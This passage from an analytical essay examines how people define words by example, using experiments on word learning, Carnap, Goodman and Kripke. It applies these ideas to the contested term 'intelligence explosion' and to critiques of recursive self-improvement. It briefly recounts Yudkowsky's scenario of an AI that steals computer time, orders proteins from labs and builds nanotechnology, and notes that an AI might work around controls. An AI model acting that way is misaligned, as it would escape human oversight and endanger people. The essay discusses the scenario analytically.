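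Suppose for simplicity that the world contains only 100 things that anybody would call an "agent". The word may cover just the 10 individual humans, 20 things if it includes organisations as well, 50 systems including animals, or all 100, down to thermostats. Each meaning includes everything in the narrower ones. Suppose also that the listener starts out thinking all four meanings equally likely. With three human examples, the likelihoods of the four meanings, from narrowest to broadest, are 1/1,000, 1/8,000, 1/125,000 and 1/1,000,000. Dividing each by their sum gives the probabilities in the middle column of figures.

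| Meaning of "agent" | After one human | After three humans | After three humans and one organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 humans | 56% | 88% | 0% |
| 20 humans and organisations | 28% | 11% | 97% |
| 50 systems, including animals | 11% | 0.7% | 2.5% |
| 100 systems, including thermostats | 6% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

After one human example, the listener is still fairly unsure which meaning is intended. After three, the narrowest meaning is eight times as probable as the next narrowest. Adding a single organisation as an example then rules out the narrowest meaning, and she becomes even more confident in the next narrowest than she had been in the narrowest.

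She can use the word without settling on one meaning. After seeing three human examples, she can judge whether a company is an agent by adding up the probabilities of all the meanings that include companies, which gives about 12%. For a cat, the total is about 0.8%.

The listener's priors also matter. If she had thought the broadest meaning a thousand times as probable as the narrowest, she would consider the two equally likely after seeing three humans as examples. A listener who gave the same prior to every possible collection of objects would learn nothing useful because, as Xu and Tenenbaum point out, the size principle would always favour the collection that contains only the examples. A commenter on *Extensions and Intensions* jokingly read the examples this way, announcing that he finally knew what red was: a certain stop sign, some guy, a traffic light, some of Yudkowsky's blood,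 a business card and a cursor on Yudkowsky's screen.

The Bayesian account deals with Quine's rabbit parts by having the learner give such meanings a prior at or near zero and choose among the rest. That explains how she succeeds if the speaker shares her sense of which meanings are natural, but it does not show that her sense is correct. The right meaning must also be among her candidates. Nobody in 1700 could have considered "H₂O" as the meaning of "water", though they could have considered "whatever this stuff really is", which is close to what Putnam and Kripke thought speakers had in mind.

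### Experiments with Mr. Frog

Xu and Tenenbaum tested the size principle on 22 students from MIT and Stanford. The students saw either one or three photographs labeled with a made-up word such as "fep", then picked out the other feps from 24 photographs of animals, vegetables and vehicles.

When students saw three examples, they usually settled on the narrowest familiar category that contained all three. After seeing one Dalmatian, or the equivalent vegetable or vehicle, they chose 96% of the closest matches (the other Dalmatians), 76% of the things in the same everyday category (the other dogs) and 9% of those in the same broad category (the other animals). After three Dalmatians, they still chose 95% of the closest matches, but only 16% of the other dogs and 1% of the other animals. After three different kinds of dog, they chose 91% of the dogs and 4% of the other animals, and after three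 different animals, they chose 87% of the remaining animals.

Thirty-six children aged three and four did the same task with toys, and their choices followed a similar but noisier pattern. Three examples may have had more effect than one only because the children heard the word more often. To test this, Xu and Tenenbaum ran a third experiment with another 36 children, in which the experimenter named a single object three times. These children accepted 40% of the objects in the same everyday category, compared with 6% for children who saw three similar objects, each named once. The number of objects apparently made the difference. A writer who mentions chess three times therefore narrows a meaning less than one who mentions three similar games.

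Other researchers disputed how far the result would hold. In *Learning Words in Space and Time* (2011), Spencer, Perone and colleagues suggested that seeing three Dalmatians side by side draws attention to what they have in common. Outside laboratories, people usually see examples one at a time. When Spencer and colleagues showed the pictures one after another, three examples no longer narrowed the word's meaning and, if anything, broadened it. In an unpublished study, *Experiments test whether sequential vs. simultaneous presentation (1) or identical exemplars (2)* (2015), Goldberg, Emberson and Treves tested 511 participants recruited online and found that the examples did narrow the meaning, whether they appeared together or one after another.

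Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, largely explained the conflict. They ran 12 experiments with 50 participants each, varying the timing and several other details that differed between the earlier studies, and reproduced both sides' results. The outcome depended on the order of the questions. If people saw one example first and three later, the three examples led them to interpret the word much more narrowly, whichever timing was used. If people saw the three examples first, the effect vanished or slightly reversed. Lewis and Frank suggest that someone who has just seen three green peppers treats the next one as the fourth, which leaves no true single-example question for comparison.

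Caplan (2025) reanalyzed the same data in *Word learning as category formation* and found that timing still matters. People who saw examples one at a time gave words broader meanings than people who saw them together, in addition to the effect of the number of examples. The size principle does not predict this difference, since 1/|h|ⁿ is the same whether the examples arrive together or one at a time. Caplan also cites Spencer and colleagues, who found no significant difference between showing three examples in sequence and showing six, although the principle implies that the meaning should keep narrowing. He proposes that learners form one rough idea of the meaning from the features that strike them and revise it only when a new example doesn't fit, rather than weighing a list of possible meanings.

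Both models predict that several similar examples shown together will narrow a word's meaning, and they differ mainly over how the mind narrows it. Someone who defines a word by example can rely on that shared prediction, while treating a figure like 88% as what an ideal listener would believe.

### Hand-picked examples and "no"

The size principle assumes that someone draws the examples at random from everything the word covers. Xu and Tenenbaum tested what happens when this is false. In one condition, an experimenter who knew the word named three similar objects. In the other, she named only the first and asked the child to point to two more, offering a sticker for getting both right. Children played safe and chose objects like the first, so they ended up with much the same three examples. But they had chosen two of them for their similarity to the first, without knowing the word, so the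 similarity gave them less reason to think the word had a narrow meaning. Children in this condition gave the word a broader meaning than those in the first, as did adults. *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning* (Lewis and Frank, 2016) repeated the comparison in five experiments and found the same difference, though a smaller one.

Psychologists call the first arrangement strong sampling, because someone chooses the examples from within the concept. They call the second weak sampling. *The Intentional Selection Assumption* describes the difference as one between a knowledgeable and a naive source. Under weak sampling, the examples can rule meanings out, but they give no reason to prefer a narrow meaning to a broad one. Three humans as examples of "agent" would leave each of the four meanings at 25%. An organisation would rule out the first meaning and leave the other three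 at a third each.

Writers who define a disputed word know what they mean by it, but they usually choose the clearest and least controversial examples rather than drawing them at random. Someone who thinks that even a thermostat is an agent might illustrate the word with three people, since nobody would object to them. A listener who applied the size principle would then be 88% sure of the wrong meaning, and more human examples would make her more sure. Yudkowsky's list of intelligent feats could mislead readers in the same way. In 2013 only humans were known to be able to do all of them, so the absence of examples from anything but brains was no evidence that he meant the word for brains alone.

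Hand-picking examples can also help. A speaker who means the broadest sense of "agent" can mention a person, a company, a cat and a thermostat. Only one of the four meanings covers all of these, so the listener can be certain which one she means without assuming anything about how she chose the examples. Only an unusual example can rule out the narrower meanings, so a speaker who wants a broad meaning should include the oddest thing she is willing to count.

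Establishing a narrow meaning requires a counterexample. Xu and Tenenbaum assign a likelihood of 0 to any meaning that includes the counterexample. If a Dalmatian is a fep and a Labrador is not, "fep" cannot mean "dog". This holds under either kind of sampling. If the speaker gives one human as an example of an agent and says that companies are not agents, only the first of the four meanings remains.

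A counterexample is most useful when it lies just outside the term's boundary. Saying that a thermostat is not an agent rules out only the broadest meaning, which three human examples had already made very unlikely. The sky is a weak counterexample to "red" for the same reason. It would not have helped the Korean speaker who thought pennies were red, but a penny would have. Another commenter on *Extensions and Intensions* recommended showing two things that are identical except in colour, and calling one red and the other not red. This makes it hard for the listener to miss which difference matters.

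### Whether people end up with the same concept

These experiments tested whether people generalise predictably from examples somebody has just given them. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, studied familiar words, which people have had years to learn. They recruited 1,799 people online and asked half about animals and half about American politicians. Each participant answered 36 questions about a single target, for example whether a finch is more like a whale or more like a penguin. Every question came up twice, and each time the participant also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree.

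People gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, so they were not choosing at random. But two different people agreed only about half the time, the rate expected by chance. Marti and colleagues grouped participants who answered alike, using a statistical method that yields few groups unless the data support more. They found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. The chance that two people were in the same group ranged from about 14% to 70% for animals and 13% to 33% for politicians.

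A second experiment reached much the same result in a different way. A thousand people answered yes-or-no questions about whether adjectives such as "smart" applied to two animals or two politicians. The method found 6 to 11 groups for the animals and 6 to 16 for the politicians. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether they are graceful. Marti and colleagues admit that some of this disagreement may come from the adjectives, since two people with the same idea of a seal could differ over what counts as graceful. They also think that more questions or more varied participants might have revealed more groups.

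The results show less about reference than they may seem to. Nobody asked the participants to sort animals into penguins and other things, and people who disagree about whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale would probably sort them identically. This is unsurprising on Putnam and Kripke's account, because the penguins help to fix what the word refers to, whatever each speaker believes about them. The differences should matter more when people have to judge whether something new is similar enough to the old cases. A thinking machine, for example, is a very untypical case of intelligence. Marti and colleagues mention a study by the linguist William Labov, who found that people drew the line between cups and bowls in different places and disagreed most about the untypical ones.

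People were also poor at noticing their differences. Unless nearly everyone agreed with them, they tended to guess that about two thirds of others would give the same answer, even when almost nobody did. Someone who defines "intelligence" by example will probably be just as confident that readers have understood. They can check by asking readers to classify a few cases that were not among the examples.

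## Referring to an event that has not happened

The Dalmatians, peppers and penguins in those experiments were real. In 2013 nobody could show readers an intelligence explosion, and nobody knew whether one would ever happen. If a word's extension is everything it applies to, the extension of "intelligence explosion" was empty, like those of "unicorn" and "goblin". There is only one empty set, so all three terms had the same extension.

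Rudolf Carnap (1955), in *Meaning and Synonymy in Natural Languages*, showed that meaning is more than extension. He imagined a German–English dictionary that swaps two translations, giving "goblin" for *Einhorn* and "unicorn" for *Kobold*. Neither creature exists, so both translations have the correct extension, yet anyone who had learned the two languages through everyday use would reject them.

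One could reply that a term's extension can include future things, as the extension of "prime minister" includes future prime ministers. If an intelligence explosion happens in 2040, the extension of "intelligence explosion" was never empty. But nobody could have known that in 2013, and a believer and a sceptic arguing then needed to mean the same thing by the phrase, whichever of them was right.

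### Carnap's possible cases

Carnap's solution was to consider possible situations as well as the actual one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Logic* illustrates it with "human" and "featherless biped". The two phrases apply to the same creatures in the actual world, but they would apply to different creatures in a world with another featherless two-legged animal. Carnap treated a word's intension as a function that takes a possible situation and returns the word's extension in that situation. The intensions of "unicorn" and "intelligence explosion" both return nothing for the world of 2013. For a world in which a machine redesigns itself over a weekend and there are no horned horses, only the intension of "intelligence explosion" returns something.

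Referring to possible situations also makes sense of claims that could be true even if no explosion ever happens. Yudkowsky asks how fast an AI could improve if it tried to improve as fast as possible and met no obstacles beyond those that already exist. That question has an answer even if somebody always stops the AI. He sets aside the possibility that a worldwide monitoring agency would prevent an explosion, because otherwise the argument can go in circles. Someone can say that an explosion doesn't matter because the monitors will stop it, and then that the monitors don't matter because an explosion is impossible.

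Carnap also described how to discover a speaker's intension. Suppose a linguist wants to know whether Karl, a German speaker, uses *Pferd* to mean "horse" or "horse or unicorn". Pointing at actual animals can't settle this, but the linguist can describe a unicorn to Karl, show him a picture of one, or point at a horse and ask about a similar animal with a horn in the middle of its forehead. Karl can answer without believing that any such animal exists.

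Karl often won't have an answer. He can easily tell which animals alive today are *Menschen*, or human beings, but if the linguist asks about a creature halfway between a man and a hawk, he may not know what to say, because he has never had to decide. Carnap called this intensional vagueness, and concluded that Karl "does not completely understand his own word". In 2013, every case of an "intelligence explosion" was hypothetical, like that creature. To mean the same thing by the term, two people would have to share Carnap's function, but they can compare only a few of its values, and for many situations neither has settled on one.

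Carnap thought that science gradually reduces vagueness about which properties define a term. The oldest chemistry books listed the properties of sulphuric acid without indicating which of them defined it, and chemists later became more precise. But chemists could experiment on sulphuric acid, whereas researchers cannot experiment on an intelligence explosion that has not happened.

### Goodman's pictures

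Nelson Goodman rejected intensions and wanted to explain meaning by extensions alone. In the theory he proposed in 1949, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) sets out, a word's primary extension is everything it applies to, and its secondary extension comes from compounds that contain it, such as "unicorn-picture". Two words have the same meaning only if they share both. "Centaur" and "unicorn" both apply to nothing, but they differ in meaning because centaur-pictures and unicorn-pictures are mostly different pictures.

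This test is very strict. The phrase "a bachelor but not an unmarried man" is a bachelor-description but not an unmarried-man-description, so "bachelor" and "unmarried man" differ in secondary extension. A similar phrase can be written for any two expressions, so no two are exactly synonymous. Goodman accepted this and treated likeness of meaning as a matter of degree.

By Goodman's standard, "intelligence explosion" was a meaningful phrase in 2013, because people had been writing about intelligence explosions since Good. His theory also fits the way children learn "unicorn" from picture books. But a child who learns the word this way has to see the picture as a picture of an animal. If "unicorn-picture" were merely a label for certain pictures, she would not know what to call a live unicorn, and she would have to learn "unicorn-story" and "unicorn-statue" separately.

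People may also disagree about which stories describe an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky does not count Hanson's economy of copied brains as one, but someone who uses the phrase for any sudden boom driven by machines would. Collecting stories does not settle the disagreement, because the two would collect different ones.

### Kripke's unicorns

Carnap and Goodman leave us with descriptions of things that don't exist. In *Vacuous Names and Fictional Entities*, a 1973 talk, Kripke warned that such descriptions may not determine what they are about. Suppose the myth describes unicorns only as animals that look like horses and have a single horn. "Unicorn" is supposed to name a species, so Kripke thinks it should apply only to animals with the right internal structure, as "water" applies only to H₂O. The myth could even include "fool's unicorns", which looked exactly like unicorns but were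 different inside, without specifying the difference. Biologists couldn't find out what it was, with no unicorns to examine. If two different species both fitted the myth, nobody could say which of them were the unicorns. Kripke concluded that we cannot say of any possible animal that it would have been a unicorn.

Kripke allowed an exception for a description precise enough to specify the animal's internal structure and its place on the evolutionary tree. Michael Dummett (1993), in *Could There Be Unicorns?*, was more permissive. He held that there would be unicorns if a single species or genus of animals resembled the unicorns in pictures. This does not settle Kripke's case of two very different species.

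Unlike stories about unicorns, Yudkowsky's claim was a forecast. Harold Noonan (2021), in *Kripke Was Right Even If He Was Wrong*, distinguishes fictional names from names introduced in error, such as "Vulcan", which was meant to name a real planet inside Mercury's orbit. Urbain Le Verrier was also trying to name something real when he calculated where an unseen planet must be to account for the motion of Uranus, and astronomers found Neptune there in 1846. "Intelligence explosion" may turn out to be like either name, although Neptune already existed when Le Verrier did his calculations, and an intelligence explosion has not yet happened.

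The philosopher Arthur Prior thought this difference was important. In an example that Robert Adams (1986) quotes in *Time and Thisness*, a prophet living before Caesar and Antony foretells one man who will be called "Caesar" and be murdered, and another who will be called "Antony" and dally with Cleopatra. The prophet then wonders whether the two might be switched, so that the second man will be called "Caesar" and be murdered. Prior considered this a spurious change of mind, because the prophet could predict that there would be men of these kinds but had not singled out two particular men whose fates he could exchange. Some philosophers disagree, and *Extending Direct Reference* starts from the observation that we sometimes use names for people and things that are wholly in the future.

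Forecasters of an intelligence explosion can avoid this dispute because they only need to describe a kind of event. If one happens, nobody will need to ask whether it was the particular explosion Yudkowsky had in mind. That leaves open whether the kind has a hidden nature, as a species does. A flood doesn't have one, so it is enough to describe water covering dry land, whatever the cause. Yudkowsky's remark about the Dyson sphere suggests he thinks of an intelligence explosion in much the same way.

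However, Yudkowsky also wants his terms to help with prediction, and for that purpose the cause may matter. One program might rewrite itself on a single computer, or a thousand companies might use AIs to design one another's chips, and both processes could end in molecular nanotechnology. A government might stop the first by switching off the computer, but it couldn't stop the second that way. Yudkowsky counts both as self-improvement. If they follow different laws, people will have to decide whether "intelligence explosion" covers both, and they will have no example from 2013 to compare them with.

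### The pile at Chicago

Yudkowsky's paper begins with a process that did happen. Fermi's team built a reactor out of uranium and graphite bricks at the University of Chicago. Adding bricks raised the multiplication factor k, because each neutron had more chances to hit uranium before it escaped. Fermi had calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers, so the team kept rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, inside the reactor while adding the 57th.

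On 2 December 1942, Fermi's team pulled one rod out six inches at a time. Each time, the neutron count rose and then levelled off. This is expected when k, the average number of neutrons each neutron produces in the next generation, is below 1, because each stray neutron then leads to a limited total of 1/(1 − k) neutrons, counting itself. The total is 100 if k is 0.99, and 1,000 if k is 0.999. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the count would keep climbing. It did, until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later. At two minutes per doubling, that is 14 doublings, or about a 16,000-fold increase.

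Someone who knew only the graph of the neutron level might have expected it to level off as it always had. Fermi knew it would not, because he understood what the neutrons were doing. Yudkowsky thinks that nobody understands thinking machines well enough to make such an exact prediction, though he hopes we can find out whether k would be below 1, slightly above it or far above it.

The pile was slow enough to control only because of its delayed neutrons. With k at 1.0006, the neutrons took about 1,155 generations to double, and the 0.6% that emerged late, from the further breakdown of fission products, stretched this to two minutes. Without them, k would have been only 0.9946 and the reaction would have died away. If the prompt neutrons, which emerge at once, had reached 1.0006 alone, all 14 doublings would have taken 1.4 seconds. In a bomb, k may be about 2.3, so the neutrons more than double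 each generation. For AI, the corresponding delay might be the time it takes to build a chip factory, and Yudkowsky calls an AI "prompt critical" if it can reinvest its gains without waiting for one.

Yudkowsky notes that an AI, unlike the pile, might look for ways around an obstacle, whereas uranium bricks do not try to push the cadmium rod back out. The pile still helps explain what he means. He points at a chain reaction and asks readers to imagine one in which the "smartish stuff" of brains takes the place of neutrons, much as Carnap's linguist could point at a horse and ask Karl to imagine it with a horn.

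### Three scenarios for k

Yudkowsky illustrates each of his three positions on k with a possible future. In the "intelligence fizzle", people could build an AI as talented as John von Neumann, but it would achieve less than he did because the easy discoveries have already been made. Millions of copies would accomplish only a little more than one. Producing people would be cheaper than producing AIs, chip makers would stop making faster chips because the extra speed added so little, and life would go on mostly as before.

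In the "intelligence combustion", where k is slightly above 1, the first AIs are expensive and do a small part of the world's thinking. As they become cheaper, economic growth speeds up until the world economy doubles in a month to a year, as Hanson predicts. The upheaval is unprecedented, but people have some chance to react.

In the explosion, an AI rewrites its own software, or buys or steals time on far more computers. By the time it runs out of these quick gains, it can work out how to predict the structure of proteins. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours, and uses the resulting proteins to build molecular factories. Soon it has nanotechnology and is making much faster processors.

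The combustion scenario is a useful counterexample because it lies close to the boundary. From the third story alone, a reader might think that "explosion" covers any extremely rapid growth, but Yudkowsky puts an economy that doubles every month in the second. He also warns that each story contains many extra assumptions. The laboratories are clearly not part of what "explosion" means, but it is harder to say whether nanotechnology is.

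The fizzle's logarithmic returns form the series log(w), log(w + log(w)), log(w + log(w + log(w))), and so on. With w at 1,000, the first round of reinvestment adds 0.0069 to the original return of 6.9, and the next adds 0.000007. Each gain is about a thousandth of the one before, so k is about 0.001. The series approaches the number x for which x = log(w + x). Starting with a million units of work instead of a thousand only doubles the first return, to 13.8, and makes k even smaller.

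This arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that most interesting tasks require exponentially more computing power for each steady gain in performance, which is not settled. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced a precise conjecture of this kind, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of "true" and "false" to n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. The hypothesis is that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero.

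In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis with algorithms that their AI systems had found. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm without human input. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Lance Fortnow's post on the blog Computational Complexity, gives OpenAI's bound. Its exponent is proportional to n log log n/√(log n), which grows slightly more slowly than n.

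This does little to weaken the case for a fizzle over an explosion. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. The observable universe has only about 2^266 atoms. Even for larger inputs, the problem size an AI could solve with w steps would grow only slightly faster than log(w), and a series built on that return would still converge.

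We were always unlikely to learn much about k from the worst cases of 3-SAT. Existing programs solve many of the large 3-SAT problems that come up in practice, and in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) Fortnow predicts that the new algorithm will never outperform those programs. Fortnow adds that, apart from breaking codes, we are running out of practical problems for which we would still need a proof that P = NP, meaning a fast method for 3-SAT and thousands of equivalent problems. We don't know whether such a method exists, but an AI does not need one to become better at research, just as people did not.

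### The 2013 feats seen from December 2026

In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold largely achieved one of the feats in the explosion scenario, predicting the structure of proteins. DeepMind built it specifically for that task, and it succeeded without rewriting its own software. Six years later, nobody has the nanotechnology, such as molecular factories, that arrives shortly after protein structure prediction in Yudkowsky's story.

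AI has also become very good at mathematics. Fortnow reports in *Open No More* (2026) that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 6 October 2026, containing solutions to 372 major open problems. The AI had solved fewer than a tenth of the problems it was given. Since then AI has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and Fortnow writes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that P versus NP has replaced it as the biggest open problem in mathematics. These successes are harder to dismiss than AlphaFold's because at least one of the models, Claude, is general-purpose.

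The October manuscripts count against the fizzle scenario, in which a machine von Neumann finds little left to discover. They do not show that k is above 1, because k depends on how much each discovery helps with the next. Claude's algorithm for 3-SAT, for example, is a better way to search, the sort of thing an AI might reinvest in its own thinking, but OpenAI's version would not speed up any real computer. Another of the manuscripts gives a way to multiply n-by-n matrices in about n^2.25 steps, compared with n³ for the schoolbook method. AI models spend much of their time multiplying matrices, but the exponent only describes how the number of steps grows for very large ones, so the new method might not make any model faster.

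Europeans once had a similar experience with unicorns. For centuries they bought what they took to be unicorn horns, until the Danish physician Ole Worm showed in 1638 that these were the tusks of narwhals, a kind of small whale. People then stopped treating the tusks as evidence of unicorns. They did so without concluding that unicorns were whales, even though the tusks matched the descriptions of unicorn horns.

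When the parts of a scenario happen separately, people who seemed to agree about a word may find they didn't. In 2013 one reader might have thought Yudkowsky's third story was an explosion because of the superhuman feats, and another because of the speed, which left people no time to react. The story had both, so neither reader had to choose, just as Karl never had to decide about creatures halfway between men and hawks. Today the first might say an explosion has begun and the second that it hasn't, though neither has changed what they meant. This may explain part of the disagreement over whether AI is already improving itself.

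We have learned enough from AlphaFold to take protein structure prediction off the list of signs, much as Deep Blue showed that a machine could play superb chess without being able to do anything else. In Yudkowsky's story, the feat mattered because the AI achieved it by improving itself and then used it to get faster processors. A single feat is therefore a poor example of an explosion. A better example would be a sequence in which each gain demonstrably helped to produce the next. Recognising it would require tracing where the gains came from, which is harder than counting neutrons in a nuclear chain reaction.

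A believer could abuse this by discarding every feat as soon as a machine achieved it without an explosion. Describing the sequence beforehand prevents that. Someone who still expects the 2013 scenario could say, for instance, that it requires an AI to design a better chip or training method, use it to build a more capable successor, and repeat this several times within a year, with each improvement at least as large as the one before.

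## Formal definitions of self-improvement that rule out an explosion

Some people have also described sequences of self-improving machines mathematically and concluded that the machines could not get far. Matt Mahoney, a programmer known for his work on data compression, asked SL4, a mailing list about the future of AI, whether anyone had a working model of recursive self-improvement (*Is there a model for RSI?*, 2008). He wanted a simulation in which simple agents make themselves more intelligent without outside hints or an external test that picks the winners. He asked why we should believe that people are about to see the real thing if nobody could build even a toy version.

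Three months later he had written a small program of this kind and a draft paper that defined what it did. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy restates the definition in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*. A goal is a function G that scores every possible output. A program has the goal G if, past some point, giving it more time never lowers its score and always raises it eventually. Roughly, a program Q improves on a program P if both have the goal G and Q scores higher in the same time. A program P₁ is recursively self-improving if it can write a program P₂ that improves on it, P₂ can write a P₃ that improves on P₂, and so on forever.

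A simple program can meet this definition, and Mahoney described his own program as "rather trivial". Suppose the score is the number a program prints, and t is the number of steps it has to run in. Version 1 prints t, version 2 prints 2t, version 3 prints 3t, and so on, and each version can write out a copy of itself with the version number raised by one. Version 1 then meets the definition.

Mahoney was stricter about where the improvement comes from. *A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008) quotes a message in which he says he might count books on how to write books, or using computers to design faster computers, but not machine learning, education, evolution or economic development. He thought a self-improving system must start with all the information it will use, know its goal and be able to test its own progress. A student, by contrast, learns from a teacher whose goals are different. In another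 exchange that Mahoney quotes, Stuart Armstrong objected that nobody had clearly defined what it means for agents to figure things out "for themselves". One of Yudkowsky's examples of self-improvement, an AI that earns money and buys server time, would be hard to fit within Mahoney's requirements because the AI has to deal with a market.

### The logarithmic bound

The limit on Mahoney's programs concerns their Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces a given thing. A very short program can print a million zeros, so a million zeros have low complexity. The shortest program that prints a list of a million coin flips is almost certainly about as long as one that contains the whole list, so the list's complexity is about a million bits.

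Suppose someone wants to produce Pₙ, the nth program in Mahoney's sequence. She does not have to write it out. She can run P₁ to get P₂, run P₂ to get P₃, and stop when she reaches Pₙ. Her program therefore has to contain only P₁, the number n, and some fixed instructions for repeating the process, which take up c bits. It takes about log₂ n bits to write n in binary, so if K stands for Kolmogorov complexity,

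K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + log₂ n + c

with a few more bits to mark where n ends. After a million generations, log₂ n is about 20, and after a billion it is about 30. Twenty bits is enough to store two letters of ordinary text.

A stronger version of the limit, which was on Mahoney's original list of arguments against self-improvement, is that a machine cannot output a machine of greater complexity. Peter de Blanc, quoted in McCabe's *Is there a model for RSI?* (2008), showed that this is false. He imagined a machine that copies itself and adds one to the model number on each copy. The line of copies never ends, but only finitely many machines are as simple as the first one or simpler, so some machine must eventually produce a copy more complex than itself. However, the copies differ only in their model numbers, and writing a larger number takes very few extra bits.

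### The missing premise

The mathematics is correct. According to Yampolskiy, it implies that self-improving programs could gain very little knowledge in practice. This rules out an intelligence explosion only if a machine cannot do much more in the world without much more Kolmogorov complexity. Yudkowsky calls this assumption "blatantly false".

A mind can easily become more complex without gaining any ability. Yudkowsky points out in *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008) that it could do so by swallowing "a bucket of random bits". Ability can also rise while complexity stays the same. He imagines a program that simulates the evolution of 10⁴⁴ organisms, about as many as have ever lived on Earth, and prints the winner. However intricate the winner is, its complexity is no greater than that of the contest's rules, because running the contest again would reproduce it.

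His most extreme example is a 400-bit program that, given unlimited memory, simulates a whole universe. Life evolves there, develops science, and spreads between galaxies. Nothing this civilization learns adds to its complexity, because the same 400 bits generate all of it. The person who wrote the program is much more complex in this sense, since it takes a great many bits to specify one particular brain, but few people would expect her to win a contest against the civilization.

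No real computer could run that program, but DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero is a more practical example. In 2017 it started with only the rules of Go, played against itself for three days, and became far better than any human player. The trained program contained millions of numbers that the untrained one lacked. But if its random choices had come from a short formula, as "random" numbers in computers often do, anyone could have recreated those numbers by running the original program again. AlphaGo Zero could therefore have become superhuman with almost no gain in Kolmogorov complexity.

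The bound does restrict some abilities. A machine that knows nothing about its surroundings cannot deduce which planet it is on without observing them. The bound also limits how many Busy Beaver numbers a machine can compute. The nth Busy Beaver number is the largest number of steps taken by any machine with n internal states that eventually stops. No program can compute these numbers for machines much more complex than itself, so an AI would need more complexity to compute more of them. Yudkowsky doubts that even a civilization spanning galaxies would reach the hundredth. A machine held back only by this limit could still do everything in his explosion scenario.

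Yudkowsky describes Mahoney's definition as one that requires an isolated system to increase its Kolmogorov complexity. This seems slightly unfair to Mahoney, since the definition in Yampolskiy's restatement doesn't mention complexity, and the complexity bound is a theorem about programs that already satisfy the definition. But this distinction makes the theorem a weaker argument against an explosion. The program that prints t, then 2t, then 3t improves its score without limit, and a million rounds of improvement add about 20 bits to its complexity. Mahoney's result could just as well show how little complexity a program needs to gain to keep improving.

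### Anton's version in 2023

The argument came back in 2023, when a Twitter user called Anton defined intelligence as the ability to make correct predictions about the world. He reasoned that a more intelligent program captures more of the world's complexity, so it must be more complex. To improve itself, a program would have to write a more complex one, which Anton took to be impossible.

*Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, a post that quotes most of his argument, rejects the inference that better predictions require a more complex program. A short program can specify an ideal reasoner, if we ignore how long it takes to run. A bad reasoner can be far more complex, because its program has to specify exactly how it goes wrong in each situation. A commenter gave a simpler example. A program that calculates a ball's path over the Moon as a parabola, from the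 ball's starting position, its velocity and the Moon's gravity, is shorter and predicts better than one that stores a hundred measurements of the path and draws straight lines between them.

Another commenter defended Anton by suggesting that he meant the first program to be the shortest one that predicts as well as it does. A better predictor would then have to be at least as long, because a shorter one would also meet the first program's standard. But as someone replied, the first AI that people write is unlikely to be the shortest program for anything. Programmers could also make an AI faster without changing any of its answers, and most people would call that an improvement, although Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure speed.

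Mahoney's list also included the argument that an agent able to produce a more intelligent agent "would already be that smart". Yampolskiy tries to turn this into a proof. Suppose a program cannot solve some problem, but it rewrites itself and the new version can. The rewriting was then part of solving the problem, so the original program could solve it, which is a contradiction. The proof works only if "can solve" includes whatever a program could do after changing itself. In that sense, a baby who will one day learn French can already speak it. Yudkowsky mocks the same idea by saying that Einstein's mother must have been "one heck of a physicist".

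### Bringsjord's hypercomputers

The computer scientist and philosopher Selmer Bringsjord based his objection on a different part of mathematics. A Turing machine is an idealized computer with unlimited memory that can compute anything an ordinary computer can. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such machine can tell, for every program, whether the program will eventually stop. A hypercomputer is a hypothetical machine that could solve problems like this one, which no Turing machine can solve.

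Bringsjord argued that no Turing machine can create a hypercomputer, and that ordinary AI could therefore never lead to superintelligence. Chalmers gives four answers in *The Singularity*, his reply to critics of his argument for an explosion. The most important is that two machines of the same computational class can differ enormously in intelligence. If human brains do nothing that a Turing machine cannot do, then mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein are all in the same class. Bringsjord gives no reason to think that Einstein was anywhere near the top of that class, so machines in it may be able to become much more intelligent than he was.

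By Bringsjord's standard, a mouse that turned into Einstein would not have improved itself. Neither would a 1980s home computer that turned into a modern data center, if we ignore both machines' memory limits. Bringsjord could answer that the data center is only faster and able to hold more information, with no fundamentally new ability. That would be a reasonable way to classify computers, but it would not help anyone predict how the data center will affect the economy.

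Chalmers's other answers concern what is physically possible:

- If nature contains processes that no Turing machine can imitate, an AI might use them to build a hypercomputer. The theorem covers only what a machine can create from its own resources and digital inputs and outputs.
- Bringsjord also argued that humans are hypercomputers, so ordinary AI can never reach even human level. Chalmers sees little reason to believe this, and thinks that the arguments for it from Gödel's theorem fail.
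- If humans are hypercomputers after all, some natural process must make them so, and engineers might be able to use the same process in a machine.

These answers would matter if superintelligence needed a hypercomputer. If Chalmers is right about Einstein and the mouse, it doesn't need one, so people can leave open whether hypercomputers are possible.

### Chollet's octopus

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, made a less mathematical case in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

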